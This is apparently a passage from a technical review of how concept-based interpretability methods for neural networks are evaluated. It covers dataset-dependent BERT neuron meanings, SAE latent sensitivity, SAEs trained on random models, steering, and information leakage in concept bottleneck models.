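Zimmermann and colleagues suggest developing a version of the MIS that researchers could use directly in training, but they also warn that it could produce models that get excellent scores while remaining hard for people to understand. The formula makes this easy, because a network could raise its MIS by making each unit's weakest images look alike, for example by having blue skies suppress every unit, without making the strong images any clearer.

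Training a network for a high MIS could also keep it from moving beyond the simple features it learns early. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training, its average MIS peaked at about 0.93 after the first round, then declined as the network became better at classifying images. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

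Optimising for an automated judge can produce concepts that people find clearer. Sun and colleagues trained ECO-Concept to learn concepts that a language model could summarise and recognise, and its concepts then came first in an intruder test with people. This result is convincing because the people who took the test had played no part in the training. If the same language model had done the final test, a high score would have shown only that the training had worked for that model.

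## Concepts that look right but respond to something else

Every judge, human or automated, relies on the examples shown, and these can be as misleading about a real unit as the street scenes are about the invented "wheel" unit. This happens for several reasons, and a test that detects errors with one cause can miss those with another.

### Top examples from a single dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meanings of neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. They fed it 624,712 sentences from four datasets and listed those that most strongly activated each neuron in the final layer. The top sentences for the same neuron, number 221, followed different patterns in different datasets. Those from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. Those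 from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
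| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

If we count each annotator separately, they reported a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences. But they reported one in 84% of the sets for neurons, so imagination can't explain most of the patterns. The top sentences did have something in common, but what they shared depended on the dataset. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, although some of these may come from a single dataset, since one set of sentences can share several properties.

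The random directions did as well as the neurons, unlike in image networks, where random directions looked meaningful less often than neurons did. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a similar result in a language model other than BERT. The individual numbers in its residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, were no more interpretable than random directions. In such networks, a coherent set of top examples is not even evidence that the unit is a special direction.

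An invented unit shows how this can happen. The last three columns give the number of sentences of each kind in three datasets.

| Kind of sentence | Activation | Questions | Encyclopaedia | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what a song means | 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Begins with a date | 0.8 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Someone takes an object out of a pocket | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Anything else | below 0.6 | the rest | the rest | the rest |

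The top ten sentences from each dataset are all of one kind, so each set suggests a different name for the concept. Merging the datasets doesn't help, because the 40 questions about songs would fill the top ten. Researchers have to display the top examples from each dataset separately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest why a real neuron might behave like this. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The furthest cluster along a direction is therefore different in each dataset.

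To test the idea about clusters, they measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.0004), but an overlap of 0.026 is weak support for their conclusion that the patterns come *primarily* from such clusters.

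Some of the changes in meaning may reflect the difference between strong and weak activations that Paulo and Belrose later found in SAE latents. For each neuron and pair of datasets, the researchers compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each dataset. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other.

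Some meanings did hold across datasets. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. Within one dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce across four datasets, but only about one in 14 of the trends found in a single dataset.

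An intruder test that takes all its sentences from one dataset would not reveal the problem, because each set is coherent. A prediction test would reveal it if people learned the concept from one dataset and were tested on another. For example, someone who learned "songs" from the Quora questions would have to guess which of two sentences from a novel activates neuron 221 more.

Sampling from the full range of activations also helps, but only within a dataset. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, descriptions scored significantly lower on random text fragments alone than on a mixture of top and random ones, much as people's accuracy falls on less extreme images. The SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

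### Inputs that fit the concept but don't activate the unit

Top-activating examples can show that the inputs that activate a unit contain wheels, but not that inputs with wheels activate the unit. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if instances of the concept activate it, and if removing or changing that part alters the role the concept plays in the prediction. He concludes that the evidence that single units represent concepts is very weak, partly because units that supposedly represent a concept often activate only weakly on it.

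Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test of the first condition for SAE latents. They define a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. The test has three steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent. Ten are its strongest examples and five are a sample weighted by activation strength.
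2. Give these texts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten more like them.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and count how many activate the latent.

The language model doesn't get a description of the latent, because a poor description could be the reason its texts fail to activate the latent. In early trials, adding automated descriptions did make the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

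The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that passed the filters, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, but the 82 are only about 6% of the high-scoring latents.

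Some of the 82 may also be included by chance, since each score comes from only ten texts. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or less. The 23 worst cases are therefore very unlikely to be accidents, unless the ten texts for a latent were all unsuitable in the same way.

However, the true share of insensitive latents could be higher than 6%, because the filters removed the latents most likely to be insensitive. To be included, a latent had to activate at least 15 times in two million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens. The second rule excluded many latents that depend on distant context, which are the closest equivalent in text to a wheel detector that responds only when there is also a road. In the million-latent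 SAEs, the filters removed 79% of latents.

The method also assumes that the new texts resemble the old ones. To check this, annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

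This check confirms that the texts look right to people, which leaves two possible explanations for a failure. The latent may detect the concept people have in mind but miss some instances, or it may detect something narrower that all the original examples happened to share. The sensitivity score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to look for a property that separates the texts that activate the latent from those that don't, as the road does for the invented unit.

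Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of similar texts that failed to activate a latent roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven smaller SAE designs, including one intended to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

One likely cause is *feature absorption*. When a dictionary contains a latent for "algebra" as well as one for "maths", training for sparsity encourages the SAE to use only the "algebra" latent on a text about algebra. The "maths" latent then fails to activate on that text, although all its top examples are still about maths. A larger dictionary can hold more such specific latents.

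The size of this decline is uncertain because the filters removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million, so the averages describe different shares of each dictionary. The decline still remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents activate. It also fits with the image-editing tests by Klotz and colleagues, in which larger dictionaries often did worse for CLIP.

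The usual two-choice task can't detect missed cases. The researcher picks the correct image because it activates the unit strongly, so a bicycle on a garage wall that doesn't activate the unit will never be the correct answer. To find such cases, people should study the examples and then choose or produce new inputs that they expect to activate the unit. The researcher runs these inputs through the network and counts how many fail to activate it. Tian and colleagues used this procedure with a language model instead of people.

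### Parts that match in the network but not to people

A prototype network matches part of a new photograph to one of its stored parts by comparing their activations, which need not reflect what people notice. But people who see the match will assume that the two parts look alike.

Suppose the activations for each part contain two numbers, one for its shape and one for traces of image compression. The network has stored a bird's head from a compressed photograph, with the values (3, 8). Another bird's head, in a new photograph without compression, has the values (3, 1), so its distance from the stored head is 7. A bird's belly in a compressed photograph has the values (1, 8), so its distance is only 2. The network therefore matches the stored head more closely to the belly than to the other head.

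In 2021, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues demonstrated both parts of this problem in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*. Barely visible changes to a photograph caused a network to match a stored head to a bird's stomach. They also trained a network on photographs in which compression was linked to the species of bird, and found that compression affected its similarity scores. The second experiment is more worrying for everyday use, because many datasets contain images from sources that use different compression, while few people will encounter a photograph altered to fool a network.

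*HIVE*, a 2022 user study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested explanations of ordinary photographs with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered two prototype networks and two methods that mark important regions of an image. For the prototype networks, participants rated how similar each pair of parts looked on a four-point scale. Their ratings matched the networks' own similarity scores only loosely.

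Participants also judged whether the network's prediction was correct. They tended to trust predictions that came with an explanation, including wrong ones, and the explanations didn't differ enough for them to reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. This makes the mismatch in similarity more serious, because many people seem to be reassured by having an explanation at all, when they could treat a poor match as a warning. Some of this trust may come from a habit of assuming that computers are right. A comparison with people who see only the prediction would show how much the explanation adds.

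Asking people to rate the similarity of pairs is a good way to detect mismatched prototypes, as long as the pairs include some that the network scores as dissimilar and people don't know which ones they are. If people see only pairs that the network scores as similar, they have no dissimilar pairs for comparison, and two brown patches of feathers will probably look similar enough.

### Images that a network treats as the same

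Conversely, inputs that look nothing alike to people can produce the same activations in a network. In vision research, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Networks have metamers too, because each layer discards information. For example, if a unit adds two pixel values, the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give it an activation of 4, and nothing that depends only on this unit can distinguish them.

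In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated metamers for many image and sound networks. To make each metamer, they started with noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound. The network then classified the metamer the same way as the original. People could often recognise metamers made from early layers, but usually not those made from late layers.

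Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and they tended to fail on the same ones as people. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, rather than something any system must ignore to recognise objects. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise. In the 2023 study of nine vision models, feature visualizations were also more helpful for a network trained this way.

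If a unit responds to a metamer that looks like noise to people, its name doesn't describe everything that activates it. This matters if someone wants to know how the network will behave on unusual inputs. The name may still be accurate for ordinary photographs. For example, a wheel detector that also responds to certain kinds of noise may reliably detect wheels in street photographs. Top-activating examples can't reveal the responses to noise, because normal collections of photographs don't contain such images.

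To test whether people can recognize a metamer, researchers show it without the original and ask them to choose what it shows from a list of categories. Asking whether it resembles the original would be too easy, since people would know what to look for. Feature visualizations also need checking because they can be unreliable, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues argued in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023).

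### Interpretable latents from a network that has learned nothing

People can also correctly identify what activates a latent but draw the wrong conclusion about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so if its latents seem as meaningful as those of a trained model, a high interpretability score is not evidence of learning.

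The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two versions also randomized the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while the other kept the trained embeddings. In a control version, they kept the other trained parameters but replaced the embeddings with new random noise each time a token appeared, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

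A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in various texts were the right ones for that latent. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, 16 randomly sampled latents from the trained version averaged 0.85, while five from the early layers of the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Overall, the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control.

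The control helps explain this result. In a model with fixed random embeddings, the token "Stark" always enters as the same vector. The random layers change that vector but don't erase it, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. One latent from a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is accurate to describe the latent as responding to that token, but the pattern was already in the text before the network processed it.

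The language model described this latent as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something, which is worse than the obvious description. It made the opposite kind of mistake with a latent from the trained model whose examples all concern Procter & Gamble. It described that latent as fragments of words, and the description scored 0.71. People would presumably do better on both.

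Commenters on a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, objected that the similar scores reveal a problem with the scoring, not with SAEs. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random model can get a high score from them alone. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic test in which an SAE trained on a random one-layer model produced many single-token latents. The researchers couldn't make much sense of the other latents, and concluded that training the model creates richer structure.

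Heap and colleagues' own data support much of this objection. They measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. Entropy is 0 if the latent responds to one token only, and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, it increased from layer to layer. In the random models, it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens *and* had accurate descriptions.

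As a result, learning can also lower a network's average score. Of the 16 latents sampled from the trained model, the four from the two earliest layers tested averaged 0.94, and the four from the two latest averaged 0.71. The later ones responded to a wider range of tokens and were harder to describe. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find meaningful features in trained models. Their claim is only about what average scores can show, and it is well supported, at least for the Pythia models.

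A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trained language model and makes parts of the SAE random instead. It reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for these partly random SAEs, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The score comes from the same kind of description test that Jin and colleagues used, but half of the test texts activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5.

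It matters which part of the SAE is random. An SAE has an *encoder*, which determines what activates each latent, and a *decoder*, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activations. In the restricted version that matched the trained SAEs, the encoder was trained without restriction, while the decoder directions started at random and could move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

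That restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. This test is the most relevant to human perception because it makes the latents respond to arbitrary things, and most of them became hard to interpret. The study is therefore better evidence that a latent's *direction* can be largely arbitrary than that people would find arbitrary *responses* just as meaningful.

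Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the features it learns are not the ones that produced them.

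Researchers can detect this problem in a human study by mixing latents from a trained network with latents from a random one, without telling participants which are which. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* included a similar baseline of random images and regions, but latents from a random network are a harder comparison because many of them are coherent. If people rate both kinds equally high, the ratings are not evidence of what the network has learned. Researchers should also match the latents by entropy, so that a trained network doesn't score lower merely because fewer of its latents respond to a single word.

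## Testing whether the model uses a concept as people read it

Two image classifiers could be identical up to the layer with the invented "wheel" unit and differ only after it. In one, the later layers raise the score for "van" when the unit responds. In the other, they multiply its response by zero, so the network doesn't use the unit. The unit responds to every image in the same way in both networks, so it has the same top-activating examples, heatmaps and name, and people will do equally well on any intruder or prediction test. Asking more people or showing them more images can't reveal which network uses the unit, because the layers that differ don't affect anything people see.

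Researchers can test whether the model uses a concept by intervening on the network, for example by switching off the associated unit and checking whether the score for "van" changes. Freiesleben's definition of representation requires this kind of test. If part of a network represents addition, removing that part should make the network fail at sums it could do before. Researchers use four main kinds of intervention, and each can give misleading results.

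| Intervention | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept from the image or the activations | The output depends on the concept | The removal may damage other things, or another unit may supply the same information and hide the dependence |
| Add the concept to an empty image | The concept is enough to produce the output | The network may rely on something else in ordinary images |
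| Change one attribute of the image | The output follows that attribute | The edit may change other attributes, and it doesn't identify the unit responsible |
| Amplify an internal unit (*steering*) | What the unit can make the model do | The amplified value may be far outside the unit's normal range |

A test of whether a model uses a concept has to measure the model's own output. Klotz and colleagues edited single attributes in photographs and measured how the latents responded, so their results concern what the latents detect, not how the model uses them.

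### Removing and adding ACE's concepts

In their 2019 removal tests, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They assigned each segment of a photograph to the nearest ACE concept, then removed the concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five caused errors on more than 80% of the images. The researchers also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order, a necessary comparison because cutting any five pieces out of a picture will do some damage. In the opposite test, adding only the five most important concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy.

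They then placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these jumbled images correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. Zebras were among the classes that worked well. A person who is correctly told that the network recognises zebras by their stripes could still misunderstand how it uses them, because the person will probably picture stripes on an animal, while scattered patches of stripes were enough for the network.

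For the basketball class, players' jerseys ranked above the ball in importance by TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the activations move slightly in a concept's direction. Anyone can recognise a jersey, but few would expect that ranking, so people would probably misjudge how much the concept matters. The score measures sensitivity to a small change in the activations, so it doesn't show how the network would classify a photograph with no jerseys. But the network also classified jumbled images of jerseys as basketball, which supports the ranking.

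Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to removal tests in general. ACE removes a concept by painting its pixels grey. The network may still respond to a jersey-shaped grey patch as it would to a jersey, and painting the jersey grey also removes most of the player. Photographs with grey holes are unlike anything in the training data, and networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Kumar and Ahuja therefore avoid removal tests. That seems too strict when a study includes a random-order comparison, since random removals leave grey holes too. But their objections are a good reason not to rely much on the exact figure of 80%.

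### Predicting the model's output from its concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative uses a *surrogate* instead of changing the image. The surrogate is a rule that calculates an output from the explanation alone, which consists of how strongly each concept is present and how important it is supposed to be. If the explanation is faithful, the surrogate's outputs will match the model's.

The result depends on how complicated the rule is allowed to be. Suppose that $a$ measures wheels and $b$ measures windows, but the explanation uses the "concepts" $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$, which mean nothing to people. A flexible surrogate can learn to calculate $(u + v)/2$, which equals $a$, and predict vans perfectly. The concepts then look faithful because the surrogate has undone the mixing, although nobody looking at the explanation could do the same.

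Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), therefore allows only a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's score for the class. The surrogate itself is not trained. SURF compares its scores for all classes with the model's, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The error in probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives 0.7 to "van" and 0.3 to "bus" while the surrogate gives 0.9 and 0.1, the error is $(0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2$.

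A check of the measure used increasingly random versions of an explanation. The error was 0 for a perfect explanation, copied from the weights of the network's final layer, 0.862 when the concepts' importances were random, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure that ignores importances gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. Another older measure trains a surrogate with about a million parameters. The surrogate matched the model's top prediction 97.6% of the time with entirely random concepts but only 9% of the time with the perfect explanation, so excessive flexibility can't be its only problem.

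Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a network that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. The table shows the five methods that did best.

| Method | Same top prediction as the model | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| NMF, from Zhang and colleagues | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |

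Matching the top prediction is a weak test, since four methods do this almost perfectly but have very different errors. The errors are also poor predictors of how well people do with a method. Grobrügge and colleagues found that people matched image regions to concepts more than twice as accurately with HU-MCD as with MCD, yet the two methods have similar errors here. When Kumar and Ahuja allowed more concepts, MCD became the more faithful of the two.

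They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but SURF may be too harsh on some of them. CRAFT calculates importance with a sensitivity analysis, and its values aren't presented as weights to add up. Multiplying them all by ten would change the SURF error without changing which concepts look most important to people. Scale can't fully explain CRAFT's result, though, because its surrogate's ranking of the classes was also almost unrelated to the model's (a rank correlation of 0.07), and multiplying every value by the same number wouldn't change that ranking.

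Another reason for the large errors is that most of the methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. Someone who wants to know why the model classified a picture as a van may not care that the van concepts give a poor estimate for pictures of lobsters, but they should care about buses, because an explanation of "van" has to account for why the model didn't choose "bus". SURF also works only on a network's final layer, where the model's own calculation is a weighted sum.

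### Interpretability scores and steering

Steering starts from a unit inside the model. For an SAE latent with direction $v$, researchers replace the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha m v$, where $m$ is typically the latent's highest recorded activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If people have understood a "cake" latent correctly, they might expect steering with it to make a language model write about cake.

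Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more understandable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the usual automated test of a language model's descriptions of the latents. To measure steering, a language model gave each output three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer without the concept scores 0.

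The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent for the two densest groups. Steering worked badly overall, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. When most latents barely steer, random error can easily hide part of a real relationship.

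The researchers then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for an earlier selection method. Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over that method, but their scores for the three models correspond to improvements of 13% to 41%.

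They also report that the link with interpretability disappeared after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But this figure relates interpretability to the *percentage gain* from selection, not to the steering score after it. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100% but still steers better. The most interpretable SAEs could therefore remain the best for steering even if they gain no more than the others. The first correlation is more useful. It suggests that a high interpretability score makes good steering somewhat more likely, but not likely enough to skip the steering test. Because it compares whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the clearest latents within one SAE steer best.

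A latent can also be easy to understand but hard to steer with, because its name usually describes what activates it, while steering depends on what it promotes. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 latents in Gemma 2 for which they had good descriptions of both. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29% of the latents. Another 64% promoted something different from what activated them but related to it, such as a latent that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% showed no clear connection between the two. One of these responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

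These shares are rough, because the researchers sorted the latents by judgement, with help from a language model. But they show that researchers need to define "the model uses the concept as its name suggests" before testing it. Promoting the names of holiday destinations is arguably just what a tourism concept should do. Hardly anyone would predict the effect of the "progress" latent from its name. One way to make the definition precise would be to ask people what they expect a latent to promote before they see any outputs, then compare their answers with the steering results.

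### Extra information behind a correct name

A concept bottleneck model may still need such tests. In the notation of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), its concept scores are $\hat{c} = g(x)$ and its class prediction is $f(\hat{c})$. The model has to use these scores because $f$ receives nothing else about the input, but a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem called *leakage*.

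Suppose a model distinguishes two species of bird using only the concept "red wing". Half of the birds in each species have a red wing, so knowing whether a bird has one doesn't help identify its species.

| Birds | Number | Score for "red wing" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, red wing | 50 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Species A, no red wing | 50 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Species B, red wing | 50 | 0.7 | 1 |
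| Species B, no red wing | 50 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept prediction is right for all 200 birds, so a person checking the model would find nothing wrong. But $f$ receives the unrounded scores, and it can learn that 0.9 and 0.3 mean species A while 0.7 and 0.1 mean species B. It then classifies every bird correctly, although it would be right only half the time if it used just the presence or absence of a red wing. The explanation "species A, because it has a red wing" would sound plausible but be false.

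The training method affects how much information leaks. *Joint* training adjusts $g$ and $f$ together, so $g$ can reduce the class prediction error by encoding extra information about the class in the concept scores. *Sequential* training finishes $g$ first and then trains $f$ on its scores. *Independent* training trains $f$ on the true concept labels instead.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested all three on grading arthritis in X-rays. They built models that each used one of ten medical concepts, and compared them with a predictor given the concept's true value. The predictor's typical error in the grade was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' errors were 0.44 to 0.50. A model can't predict the grade better from a concept than the concept's true value allows, so the joint models' concept scores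 must have contained other information.

Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models free of this problem because the models' errors were close to those of the true values. In their results, however, the sequential model had a slightly lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts. Their heatmaps for a model of birds also covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the legs for "leg colour". They rightly treated this as weaker evidence, since the heatmap methods may not suit such models.

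Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential models do leak. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data with no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so the concepts couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The scores vary with how much a digit looks like a 4 or a 5, so they contain information about its shape.

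Leakage can also make up for a concept missing from the list. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to tell whether at least two were present. A model that knows only two of them can be certain when they agree but has to guess when they differ. Its best possible AUC, the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one, is

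$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.875,$$

because half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones fall in the uncertain group, where ranking is a coin toss. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Its two scores had taken on information about the third. People reading the explanation would conclude that two concepts are enough for the task, which is wrong.

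### Measuring and reducing leakage

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which brings accuracy in the bird example back down to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class, accuracy was high with unrounded scores and close to 50% with rounded ones. Rounding discards the model's uncertainty about a concept, so the study also tried averaging many rounded predictions, and accuracy on the same data stayed near 50%. But an average of many zeros and ones is again a fine-grained score, so averaging needs to be checked on each new task.

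*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *Concepts-task leakage* is how much more a learned score reveals about the class than the true concept label does. In the bird example, the true label reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. *Interconcept leakage* is the same comparison between one concept and the others. The measure does not penalise a concept whose true label is itself informative.

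The bird example shows that rounded scores can leak by the 2025 paper's own measure, although the paper states that they can't by definition. Suppose the concept model wrongly gives a rounded score of 1 to ten birds of species A that have no red wing. Now 60 birds of species A and 50 of species B have a 1, so guessing "A" for 1 and "B" for 0 is right for 110 of the 200 birds, or 55%. Five extra percentage points hardly matter for one concept, but a model with a hundred concepts could combine many such mistakes. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

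Removing leakage usually makes a model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favour of leakage. Leakage may well be welcome to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it is a defect for someone who reads the concept scores as reasons, however accurate the model is. A designer who wants both accuracy and readable reasons could add a separate channel for the extra information, without labelling it as a concept. This isn't guaranteed to work. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a spare unit for the missing concept, the named units still leaked, and the spare unit didn't reliably pick up the concept.

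### Concepts that always appear together

Leakage adds information to a score that otherwise fits its name. A score can also match its name on every test image while the model detects something else that always occurs with the named concept. For *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a photograph of a bird. The model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape, and it did so for two of the three even after they removed the whole head.

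To see when this happens, they trained models on artificial scenes with six kinds of solid shape, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). They controlled how often these two shapes appeared together, then tested the models on scenes where the shapes appeared independently. When the shapes had always appeared together in training, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. It had apparently learned to detect the torus, the easier shape, and to report both shapes when it detected one. With plenty of training data, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when the correlation was about 0.9 or more, but with less data it fell at lower correlations too.

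An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so it doesn't reveal the failure. Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain just one. For birds, the difference was largest for the most strongly correlated attributes. Giving more weight to images with just one concept during training improved accuracy, for example from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere at a correlation of 0.94. But if two concepts always appear together in the training data, someone has to make images that contain just one.

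### A formal condition for alignment

These failures suggest a precise account of what it would take for a unit to mean what its name says. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) approaches the question with a causal framework, and causal terms are useful here because they separate what merely goes together from what makes a difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an input $x$ as the product of concepts $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and *nuisances* $n$, which are everything else about it, such as the lighting. The model calculates a representation $z_j$ for each concept. In this notation, we can require two things of $z_j$:

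- If we change the other concepts or the nuisances and keep $c_j$ fixed, $z_j$ doesn't change.
- If we increase $c_j$, $z_j$ increases.

The invented "wheel" unit breaks the first rule because removing the road changes its response even though the wheel stays the same. The "red wing" score also breaks it, because it differs between two birds with equally red wings. The second rule excludes a unit that encodes only the concept, but in a way people would misread, such as using a low value to mean "present".

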